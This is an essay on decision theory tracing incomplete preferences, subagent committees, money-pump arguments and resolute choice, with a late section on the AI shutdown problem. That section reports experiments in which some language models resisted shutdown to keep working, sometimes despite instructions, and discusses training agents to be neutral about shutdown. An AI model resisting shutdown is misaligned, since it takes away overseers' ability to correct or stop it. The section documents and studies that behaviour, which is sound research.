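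Weak utility did not satisfy him because it can rank pepperoni and mushroom in either order, and both orders suggest a preference that the agent doesn't have. So he replaced the single number with a committee of two members, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms. Their scores are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings. The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers nobody's score. It would accept adding mushrooms to a pepperoni pizza, but not replacing the pepperoni with mushrooms, because that would lower the first member's score.

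Wentworth pointed out that a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension of the preferences. The pizza agent needs two members, and an agent with complete preferences needs only one. Other agents need far more, since in some known examples 2n options require n members. One reader worried that a realistic agent might need more members than there are atoms in the world, because the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms. Another replied that human preferences are not random and probably need far fewer.

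The committee can also model preferences that depend on history. You might prefer New York to Boston if you came from Washington, but Boston to New York if you came from Philadelphia. Wentworth split New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". Because you can't move directly from one to the other, you have no preference between them, and the dependence on history becomes an ordinary gap in your preferences.

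Wentworth's main example was a financial market, where the hidden history is the distribution of wealth among the traders. He also suggested that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee, and that this gave a theoretical basis for the popular idea that a mind consists of competing parts. A reader objected that people who hold that idea mean something more substantial than a few missing preferences. This is a good objection, because the theorem shows only that one can describe the agent's behaviour with a committee, not that the agent contains one. Wentworth agreed that these were separate questions, but conjectured that evolution would more easily produce an actual committee.

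### The academic versions

The mathematician Robert Aumann published *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* in 1962. He dropped completeness from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and showed that, under suitable conditions, there is still a utility function whose expected value respects every preference the agent does have:

if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y)

Here x ≻ y means that the agent prefers x to y. If x ≻ y, then x has higher utility than y, but the converse need not hold, as in weak utility. Marcel Richter in 1966 and Bezalel Peleg in 1970 studied such functions for infinite sets of options, and economists call them Richter-Peleg utilities. Wentworth appears to have rederived the idea and given it his own name, although a standard term existed. His version is the easy case, because finitely many options only need to be listed in an order that respects the preferences.

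The committee is equally familiar. In 2002 the economist Efe Ok gave conditions under which several utility functions together represent incomplete preferences in both directions:

x ≿ y if and only if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every i

The symbol ≿ means "at least as good as". If each uᵢ is read as a committee member, this is the rule of unanimous consent. Economists call it a multi-utility representation.

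In 1986, Truman Bewley had already described the agent's habit of keeping what it has unless something else is definitely better. He called this the inertia assumption and applied it to people who are unsure of the probabilities. Someone might think, for example, that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 40 and 60 percent. A bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't has an expected value of minus $2 at 40 percent and plus $2 at 60 percent. Bewley's agent prefers a change only if it looks better under every probability in the range, so this person turns down the bet, and the opposite bet as well. If the prize for rain rises to $20, the bet is worth at least $2 across the whole range and the person takes it. This is the pizza agent's rule, with committee members who disagree about the chance of rain instead of the toppings.

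Inertia can guide a choice only when the agent has a starting point. One LessWrong reader asked what the pizza agent would do if it had no pizza and someone offered it a choice of pepperoni or mushroom. Wentworth answered that the preferences don't determine this, and that it depends on the agent's internal structure. Bewley's assumption has the same gap, since it covers when to leave the status quo but not how to choose without one.

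### The problem he called wide open

*Why Subagents?* covers only options the agent gets for certain. Wentworth conjectured that, under uncertainty, a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers can represent any path-dependent system that wastes nothing. He called this a "wide-open problem" that he had not begun to tackle.

A large part of it was closed. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the relevant theorem and credit it to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004). Take an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, with completeness removed and continuity slightly strengthened. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

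p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U

Each sum runs over the possible outcomes x, so it is the lottery's expected utility according to one committee member. The converse also holds, and the preferences are complete exactly when a single utility function can represent them.

A lottery with a 60 percent chance of both toppings and a 40 percent chance of plain cheese gives each member of the pizza committee an expected utility of 0.6. A coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom gives each of them 0.5, so the committee will exchange the coin toss for the lottery. It won't exchange a certain pepperoni pizza for either, because the first member's expected utility would drop below 1.

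Wentworth noted that a finite committee is enough when there are finitely many options, but this can fail once agents also choose between lotteries over those options. Danan and colleagues give an example with four outcomes in which the utility functions fill a disc, and no finite committee could reproduce those preferences. Guaranteeing a finite committee requires a further axiom.

Shapley and Baucells called their paper *Multiperson Utility*, so treating the utility functions as people was not new either. Danan and colleagues point out that a society can have incomplete preferences even when every individual in it has complete ones. In the extreme case, society prefers one lottery to another only when everyone agrees, which is how Wentworth's committee decides.

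That theorem assumes that every member accepts the same probabilities, but Wentworth asked for Bayesians, who each have their own. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane covered this case in 1995, and Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gave a simpler treatment for finite cases. Here each member is a pair, a probability distribution and a utility function, and the agent prefers one gamble to another when every pair ranks them that way. Nau remarks that this has "an appealing multi-Bayesian interpretation". However, dropping completeness from the usual axioms also allows members whose utilities vary with the circumstances, such as someone who values the same prize more when it rains, so Nau needed a stronger axiom to build the committee entirely from ordinary Bayesians.

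The part about path dependence is harder to judge. As Wentworth does, one can treat "New York from Philadelphia" as an outcome and apply the theorem to lotteries over such outcomes. But the theorem then assumes that the system obeys independence over those lotteries, whereas Wentworth hoped to derive the committee from the system wasting nothing. Hammond's work shows that this derivation requires assumptions about dynamic choice. Economists had worked out how to represent such preferences, but had left open whether efficiency alone would force a system to have them.

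The literature was not hard to find, since Wentworth used the same phrase as economists, "incomplete preferences". A reader eventually posted a link to the paper by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok under *Why Subagents?* and summarised it as a proof that one always gets a "veto council" of utility functions.

### The contract that completes the preferences

LessWrong writers were still linking to *Why Subagents?* in October 2025, but by then Nate Soares of MIRI had persuaded Wentworth to withdraw its main claim. Soares (2023) published a version of their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

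The dialogue's example is a market in peppers and mushrooms with two traders. Alice and Bob want more of both, but Alice cares more about peppers. If she holds p peppers and m mushrooms, she ranks her holdings by p² × m, while Bob ranks his by p × m². Suppose one of them owns nearly all of the market's 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 30,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice is the owner, her score rises from 72 trillion to 81 trillion and the market accepts. If Bob is the owner, his score falls from 24 trillion to 9 trillion and the market refuses. No utility function over the market's totals fits both decisions. (Soares's original figures contain a mistaken derivative, but the point holds with corrected ones like these.)

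Soares replied that we shouldn't expect the market's preferences to depend only on totals, since they could also depend on who gets what. Wentworth answered with two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would end up where he started. Alice could then give Bob one pepper, leaving each of them a pepper better off. Soares expected capable agents to find some way to collect such gains.

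Wentworth and Lorell (2023) made this into a general argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, prompted by a proposal of Thornley's to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down. The two authors, John and David, have to share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
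| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David share a pizza. From time to time, someone offers to swap it for another, and either of them can veto the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though the two swaps together would have given them pepperoni.

In the 2019 example, pepperoni and mushroom could be called a tie, and the only problem was that the agent would not swap them for free. In the new example, ties don't work, for the same reason as in Kay's case: anchovy would have to tie with both mushroom and pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete.

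Their solution is a contract signed before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto over moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his over moves from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that over 100 evenings the last offer is to replace mushroom with anchovy on 10 and anchovy with pepperoni on 20. If both men give up these vetoes, John loses 10 points on the first group of evenings and gains 40 on the second. David gains 20 on the first and loses 20 on the second, so he has no reason to sign.

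Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomise the contract. John gives up his veto, and a coin toss at the signing decides whether David gives up his. On average, 10 mushroom evenings become anchovy and 10 anchovy evenings become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy evenings stays the same, so the net effect is to replace 10 evenings of mushroom with 10 of pepperoni. John and David each expect to be 10 points better off.

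In "Why Not Subagents?", John Wentworth and David Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent with such preferences can always do better by its own standards by committing to fill some of the gaps in them. They also prove that preferences that are not strongly incomplete can be represented by a utility function. An agent that keeps improving its commitments should therefore end up maximising utility.

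One reader objected that the coin may leave David with his veto, in which case the gap remains. Wentworth answered that the argument needs only some contract that improves matters, since this shows that the original preferences were not the best available. Another reader noted that completing the preferences doesn't establish the independence axiom, so the argument supports utility but not expected utility. Wentworth said he hadn't looked into independence.

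The post lists other weaknesses. John and David must agree about which offers are likely. They must also plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. That combination is odd in a person, though it might describe a designer who fixes the preferences of a simple machine. Thornley replied with a decision rule, the Caprice Rule, that lets a far-sighted agent collect the same gains and keep the gaps in its preferences.

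### When a market behaves like one agent

*Why Not Subagents?* has an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". Economists had reached much the same conclusion decades earlier. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market divides goods as a planner would if the planner maximised a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. This gives the market a utility function over totals:

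U(C) = the largest possible value of λ₁u₁(c₁) + … + λₙuₙ(cₙ), where c₁ + … + cₙ = C

C is the total amount of goods, cᵢ is person i's share, and λᵢ is the weight on that person's utility, which is generally larger for richer people. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are the logarithms of their scores and their weights are equal, the market ranks totals by the number of peppers times the number of mushrooms. As Alice's weight grows, the market's ranking approaches hers.

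Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) applied the idea to groups that share risks, such as investors who finance an oil well together. If the members hold the same beliefs and agree beforehand on an efficient way to split any gains or losses, the group evaluates gambles like a single expected utility maximiser. In 1982 George Constantinides extended this to asset prices over many periods. He assumed complete markets, where people can trade claims on every contingency. Cochrane (2023) explains that this would require insurance against every risk, including losing your job, and calls the assumption false.

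The contract between John and David serves the same purpose as those insurance markets. Alice and Bob's market had no stable utility function because each trade could change who was rich, and with it the weights. If they settle in advance what happens after every possible offer, the weights stay fixed. We can also read the pizza contract as a choice of weights. Adding David's and John's utilities gives sausage 8, pepperoni 5, anchovy 4, mushroom 3 and cheese 0, which is the order they get when both give up their vetoes. Danan and colleagues explain the general result behind this, which John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group and its members all have complete expected utility preferences, and the group goes along with its members whenever they are unanimous, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

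The economics in *Why Not Subagents?* is mostly a rederivation, in a setting without prices or money. Wentworth and Lorell added the application to a single agent that might rewrite its own preferences. They also challenged economists who deny that real markets behave like one agent to explain why nobody has got rich by selling the missing contracts. A reader pointed to the cost of writing contracts and to a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. It shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary arrangement without a subsidy can generally guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain, so there can be gains that nobody is able to collect.

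All these results take the distribution of wealth as given. William Gorman asked when it makes no difference, so that a market's total demand depends only on prices and total income. In papers of 1953 and 1961 he showed that the best utility person i can reach with income yᵢ at prices p must have the form

vᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)yᵢ

The function b has to be the same for everyone, which means everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition, because she spends two-thirds of any budget on peppers and he spends one-third. Moving $300 from her to him therefore cuts their total spending on peppers by $100.

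Sandomirskiy (2023) describes a less demanding kind of aggregate consumer, whose preferences may depend on the distribution of income. It exists whenever each person keeps buying goods in the same proportions as they get richer. If Alice has three-quarters of the total income, this consumer spends seven-twelfths of the total on peppers, which is the average of the shares Alice and Bob spend on peppers, weighted by their incomes. Cochrane likewise says that a representative agent still exists without complete markets, provided that its utility depends on how consumption is distributed.

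### The search and the bounty

*Why Subagents?* says that economists call a market's lack of a utility function "nonexistence of a representative agent". In 2022 a commenter reported that he and Ryan Kidd had searched the economics literature for a proof and found nothing general enough to be useful, though one paper ruled out utility functions of a particular form. Someone had offered a bounty for a suitable paper, but nobody had produced one. The commenter thought the result was original and not hard to show informally.

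The searchers had found Jackson and Yariv (2020), *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*. In that paper, a representative agent values a total at the weighted average of the utilities individuals get from their shares, however the total is divided. Moving peppers from a rich person to a poor one therefore can't change the average, so another pepper must be worth as much to someone with thousands as to someone with none. Jackson and Yariv prove that everyone's utility must be linear in what they receive. The searchers correctly objected that a market might have a utility function of some other form. Negishi's is an example, because it values a total using only the best division.

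The searchers made the same objection to Gorman's result, but it fails there. Suppose a market had a utility function over totals, of any form, that applied however wealth was distributed. Its demand would then be whichever affordable total had the highest utility, so it would depend only on prices and total income. Gorman analysed that situation, and it requires everyone's preferences to meet his condition, which most people's don't. The searchers had therefore found the general result for markets in which people buy at given prices, but set it aside.

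In 2023 the commenter offered a different explanation. After consulting the earlier search, Wikipedia and ChatGPT, he was 90 percent sure that "representative agent" means that a market's preferences resemble a typical individual's, and that the term doesn't cover whether a market has complete preferences at all. This is partly right. Economists use the term in several ways, and the titles of Negishi's, Wilson's and Constantinides's papers don't contain it. Someone searching for proofs that there is no representative agent could easily miss the theorems that give the conditions for one to exist.

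The searchers passed over relevant theorems partly because of their search terms, but also because economists had proved those theorems for other purposes. The searchers already knew that efficient markets act as if they were maximising a weighted sum of utilities, though they didn't know this as Negishi's result. They were looking for a coherence theorem, one that assumes only that a market wastes nothing and derives what its members must be like. A doctoral student in microeconomics told them that most economists study representative agents to simplify models or to compare people's welfare.

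## A rule that protects incomplete preferences from money pumps

John and David lost out by refusing trades, but an agent with gaps in its preferences can also lose by accepting them. The philosopher Ruth Chang published the basic example in 1997, and Gustafsson analysed it in *Money-Pump Arguments* as the Single-Souring Money Pump, where a souring is a slightly worse version of an option.

Kay, who cannot rank a beach holiday against a painting course, can play the victim. She has booked seven days at the beach (A). She likes six days (A−) less, and she has no preference between the painting course (B) and either holiday. A travel agent tells her in advance what she will face:

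- Node 1: she keeps A, which ends the matter, or gives it up and goes on to node 2.
- Node 2: she takes B or A−.

At node 1, Kay does not prefer A to the course, so she may go on to node 2. There, she does not prefer the course to A−, so she may take A−. If she does both, she gets six days at the beach (A−) when she could have had seven (A), so she has followed a dominated strategy without acting against any of her preferences.

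But Kay's preferences don't require either step. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and admits it is a poor way to swindle someone. If Kay takes the course at node 2, the travel agent has merely exchanged a course for a holiday. The professor in the dean's office was worse off than Kay, because his preferences required him to pay.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposed a rule that prevents money pumps in *There are no coherence theorems*. Once an agent has turned down an option, it never chooses anything it likes less than that option. If Kay turns down seven days at the beach, she may not later choose six, so she takes the course. This does not go against her preferences, since she never preferred six days to the course.

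Thornley also proved that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices and plan around them. Suppose the agent turns down A at node 1 and then has to choose between B and C. The policy requires it to act against a preference only if the agent prefers A to B, so that B is forbidden, and prefers B to C, the only option left. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. An agent that could foresee that both options at node 2 were worse than A would have chosen A, so it never reaches a node where the policy conflicts with its preferences. Thornley says that the proof extends easily to larger trees.

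The assumption about foresight is the most demanding. Suppose Kay gives up her seven days expecting to take the course, finds the course full, and can now choose only between six days and five, both of which the policy forbids. Thornley responds that any loss in such cases comes from the agent's ignorance and need not show a defect in its preferences. That is reasonable, although an AI working in the real world will rarely have a complete list of future offers.

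### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson agrees that Kay can escape the two-step pump, but he thinks she must do so at node 1. He argues that it is irrational to give up seven days and then take six, so at least one of those choices must be irrational. It can't be the one at node 2, because by then the seven days are gone and six days are no worse than the course. So the irrational choice is at node 1. Whether a choice is rational also cannot depend on what the agent does later, so giving up the seven days is irrational even if Kay goes on to take the course.

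This gives him a rule of precaution. Do not give up an option to reach a later choice where you might reasonably end up with something worse and cannot end up with anything you prefer. A cautious Kay keeps her seven days. Gustafsson then constructs a longer sequence, the Precaution Money Pump, in which the caution costs her a day. In a version for Kay, she again starts with seven days at the beach, and the travel agent makes up to four offers:

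| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six days at the beach | She receives offer 2 |
| 2 | Five days at the beach | She receives offer 3 |
| 3 | The full painting course | She receives offer 4 |
| 4 | A slightly shorter painting course | She keeps seven days at the beach |

This example assumes that none of these small changes settles her choice between painting and the beach. She reasons backwards from offer 4, which she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks the shorter course and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the full one, so she cautiously accepts the full course. Offer 2 is then a choice between five days at the beach and the full course, and she might take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks leaving her with five days and cannot lead to anything she prefers to six, so she accepts six. She ends up with one day fewer than the seven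 she could have kept by refusing every offer.

Thornley's policy removes the need for caution. If Kay has refused the full course, she will not accept the shorter one, and if she has refused six days, she will not accept five. She can foresee this, so she has no reason to accept offer 1. Gustafsson had already considered a similar case, in which people are certain that they would settle such choices by a fixed tie-breaking rule. He replies that his argument makes no assumption about what they expect to do. He thinks their certainty could matter only if breaking the rule later would be irrational, and decision-tree separability implies that it would not be.

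### "Not a new idea"

Gustafsson made these points himself in the comments on Thornley's post. He wrote that Thornley seemed to be giving up decision-tree separability, which amounted to a form of resolute choice that the book rebuts. He added that this form was "not a new idea" and that he had called it the "Conservative Approach" on pages 73 and 74.

The dates support him. Cambridge University Press published Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* online on 19 September 2022, and Thornley posted *There are no coherence theorems* on 20 February 2023. The book traces the Conservative Approach to a 1995 paper by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. An agent that follows this approach sticks to its adopted plan unless it prefers to deviate. This is milder than the resoluteness of Ulysses, who has to act against his preference.

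Thornley worked in academic philosophy. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute and wrote the post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He also knew the book, since his post takes Chang's example from page 26 and cites a footnote on page 3. But the post does not mention resolute choice or the pages that discuss the Conservative Approach. He probably worked out the policy himself without connecting it to either, which would make it a rederivation, though only he could confirm that.

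The two rules are similar and prevent the same loss in Chang's example, but they are not equivalent. Suppose Kay gives up her seven days, planning to take the course, and at node 2 the travel agent unexpectedly offers the seven days again. The Conservative Approach requires her to take the course, because that was her plan and she doesn't prefer the holiday. Thornley's policy allows either, because neither is worse than anything she has turned down. His agent needs to remember what it turned down but doesn't need to have made a plan.

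### Should it matter what Kay turned down?

Gustafsson's main objection is that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. At node 2, Kay can no longer have seven days at the beach, and nothing she can still choose is better than six days there. He denies that his argument depends on agents having poor memories. Kay may remember the seven days, but he sees no reason for her to care about them.

The same reasoning applies at offer 4 in the longer sequence. If Kay planned to keep her seven days, she ruled out the shorter course only because the full course was better. By offer 4 the full course is no longer available, so she no longer has that reason to rule out the shorter one.

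The economist Mark Machina gave a well-known example for the opposing view. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favours Abigail. The mother can still give the treat to either child, just as she could before the toss, but now she prefers to give it to Abigail. What has already happened seems to have changed what she should do.

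Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes, and the mother's preferences don't violate separability. He doesn't let Kay redescribe her six days in the same way, because he thinks it is irrational to care about past exploitation for its own sake. He acknowledges that this substantially restricts what people may prefer. The case for separability therefore rests partly on a judgment about what is worth caring about.

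Some writers on AI reject separability altogether. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on Gustafsson's book, argues that his whole chain of arguments depends on separability and that updatelessness invalidates it. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present evidence, so branches it can no longer reach still affect its choice. This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts separability, since they will object that updatelessness violates it.

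Gustafsson also replied that wanting to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify Thornley's policy, because Kay could avoid them just as well by completing her preferences. That is true, but the coherence argument depends on this being the only way to avoid them, so Thornley only had to show that there is another.

Thornley's best defence is that he was assessing a forecast about machines, while Gustafsson was judging what is rational. In his book, Gustafsson says explicitly that he is not trying to show that orderly preferences are useful, or that anyone is likely to meet a money pump. He assumes that if some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. That assumption doesn't help to forecast what machines will do. A machine that passes over six days at node 2 may violate a norm, but it loses nothing by its own preferences,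 so neither the machine nor its developers need to change it to avoid losses.

Gustafsson answered that he did not see why consequentialism, by which he means judging choices only by what can still result from them, would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. But even if AI systems ought to be consequentialists in this sense, they might not be. He also writes in his book that the Conservative Approach conflicts with separability only if one adds that it would be irrational to abandon the plan. This helps Thornley because a machine could follow the policy as a habit, with no view about whether breaking it would be irrational. Thornley still has to explain why a machine would acquire the habit, which an agent with complete preferences does not need.

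### The Caprice Rule

In reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule, which extends the policy to whole plans. The name comes from a rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for people who hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. They may choose any option with the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 percent may take an even bet on rain or refuse it, whereas Bewley's cautious agent has to refuse.

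Under the Caprice Rule, an agent discards any plan when it prefers another available one, and chooses freely among the rest. It also never accepts something worse than an option it has turned down. A pizza committee that follows the rule can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, which leaves both members better off, but it cannot make those trades in reverse.

The objection is that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, which forum writers call trammelling. A committee that has given up pepperoni for anchovy must refuse mushroom from then on, as if it preferred anchovy to mushroom. After enough of these choices, the committee might be hard to distinguish from a utility maximiser.

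Petersen took up both issues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which sets two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences permit but don't require doing so. Without a policy, Kay fails the second standard in Chang's example.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adapts one from academic philosophy. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argued that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, and proposed a choice rule called Strong Maximality. An agent following it removes every option it likes less than another, then removes anything it considers exactly as good as a removed option. Petersen applied this to plans and added a tie-breaker that excludes plans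 that were, at an earlier point, worse than another available plan.

An agent that uses this rule and predicts its own later choices meets both standards, even under uncertainty. The proof also covers cases in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, as with the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Incomplete preferences therefore do not commit an agent to dominated strategies. The proof uses a procedure from the 1995 paper by Rabinowicz that Gustafsson also credits for the Conservative Approach. Petersen openly combines academic work to reach a new result, citing Rabinowicz's paper along with Hammond and Bradley.

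The answer on trammelling is less conclusive. When an agent knows all its possible future choices, Petersen argues informally that no trammelling occurs. If a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water sets off towards one of them, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either at the start. When new options can turn up unexpectedly, Petersen proves a limit on trammelling. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes, then however many choices it faces, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. Kay may lose the freedom to choose between six days at the beach and the painting course, but she can still choose freely between her best holiday and her best course.

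This limit applies only if the options can be sorted that way, and Wentworth and Lorell's pizzas can't be. Their committee can compare anchovy with sausage and sausage with pepperoni, but not anchovy with pepperoni.

A commenter objected that Petersen had only moved all the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The commenter argued that the machine's freedom to choose differently at the start is of little help to someone who wants to be able to switch it off. It might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. The reply was that what the agent may choose at the start shows whether it has a preferential gap at all. That is correct, but it doesn't address the commenter's objection, which was about how the agent behaves after it has chosen.

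### Machines that do not mind when they are switched off

Thornley's interest in preferential gaps comes from the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is hard. An agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if nobody presses the button will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

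So the agent should have no preference either way. Indifference would not be enough, because a single extra coin in a longer run would give the agent a reason to protect itself from shutdown. With a preferential gap, the agent can still lack a preference after the coin is added. Thornley therefore wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory, or run, is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent prefers five coins to four in a short run, and eleven to ten in a long one, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. The runs of each length then form one of Petersen's classes, provided that the agent can compare all of them with one another.

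POST does not settle what the agent does when it is unsure how long it will run. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions together imply what he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how probable each possible run length is.

Suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run with four coins or a long run with ten, and can pay one coin to cut the chance of the short run to 10 percent. An ordinary maximiser pays, because this raises its expected total from 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 coins to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 coins. Thornley's agent keeps its coin, because paying would leave it with three coins instead of four in a short run and nine instead of ten in a long one. This addresses the commenter's worry about a machine that defends its plan, but it relies on the further conditions, since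 preferential gaps alone would not guarantee it.

Other researchers have also used incomplete preferences for this problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and receives a shutdown instruction along with them. The machine could block the instruction or issue one itself. One of the paper's conditions is that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

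Thornley's group has tried to train the behaviour directly. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward function called DReST, which pays an agent less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Their simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could alter how long a run lasted. The group measured two things:

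Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ most coins obtainable at length l)

Each sum runs over the possible lengths l, and Pr(l) is how often the agent's policy produces that length. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a Neutrality of 1, and one that chooses the same length 90 percent of the time has a Neutrality of about 0.47. An agent that collects every coin it could have collected in the time available has a Usefulness of 1. The agents learned to do well on both measures. Thornley and colleagues first called the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and later renamed it the POST-Agents Proposal.

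In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved from these simple learners to neural networks. They used DReST to train agents with two standard reinforcement learning methods and to fine-tune two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agents remained neutral and useful on tasks they had not seen in training. This is encouraging evidence that the behaviour generalises, but choosing a run length at random in a test task is much easier than giving up a chance to avoid shutdown during real work. The models were also far less capable than the systems the proposal is meant for.

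Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices too much. He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: either you will go to jail for not paying your taxes or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you should not pay. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to jail. Thornley's agent similarly ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs. Causal decision theorists argue the same way for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but there the choice cannot change what the boxes contain.

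In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins on the grid. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The neutrality that stops the agent from resisting shutdown therefore also stops it from reliably continuing when its owner would want it to. Yet both agents score a perfect 1 for Usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

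Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. The theorem concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request would give the agent reason to think that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about human wishes might then prefer to stop. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The comparison assumes that the machine cares enough about human wishes to stop, and Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the machine does not.

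The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply.

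## Updateless decision theory and resolute choice

The essay that used updatelessness against Gustafsson relied on an idea LessWrong writers developed in 2009, that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it had its present evidence. Philosophers had debated similar advice since at least 1990, mostly under the name "resolute choice", and two economists encountered it in 1997 while studying a decision problem about a forgetful driver.

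### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) supplied the standard example. Omega, the usual forum name for a predictor that is honest and almost never wrong, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You knew nothing about this before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

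Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

The deal is worth nothing to someone who would refuse to pay. Anyone who heard about it before the coin toss would want to commit to paying, perhaps by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused. But the coin has already landed, so you gain nothing by paying the $100 now.

Omega only has to predict slightly better than chance for paying to be the better policy. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability a, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. Payers then expect 5,000a − 50 dollars and refusers expect 5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 0.505.

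Causal decision theorists refuse to pay because paying causes nothing good. Evidential decision theorists refuse too. They take only one box in Newcomb's problem because that choice is good news about what the closed box contains, but here they already know how the coin landed, so the only news in paying is that they are $100 poorer. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists both theories as refusing and updateless decision theory as paying.

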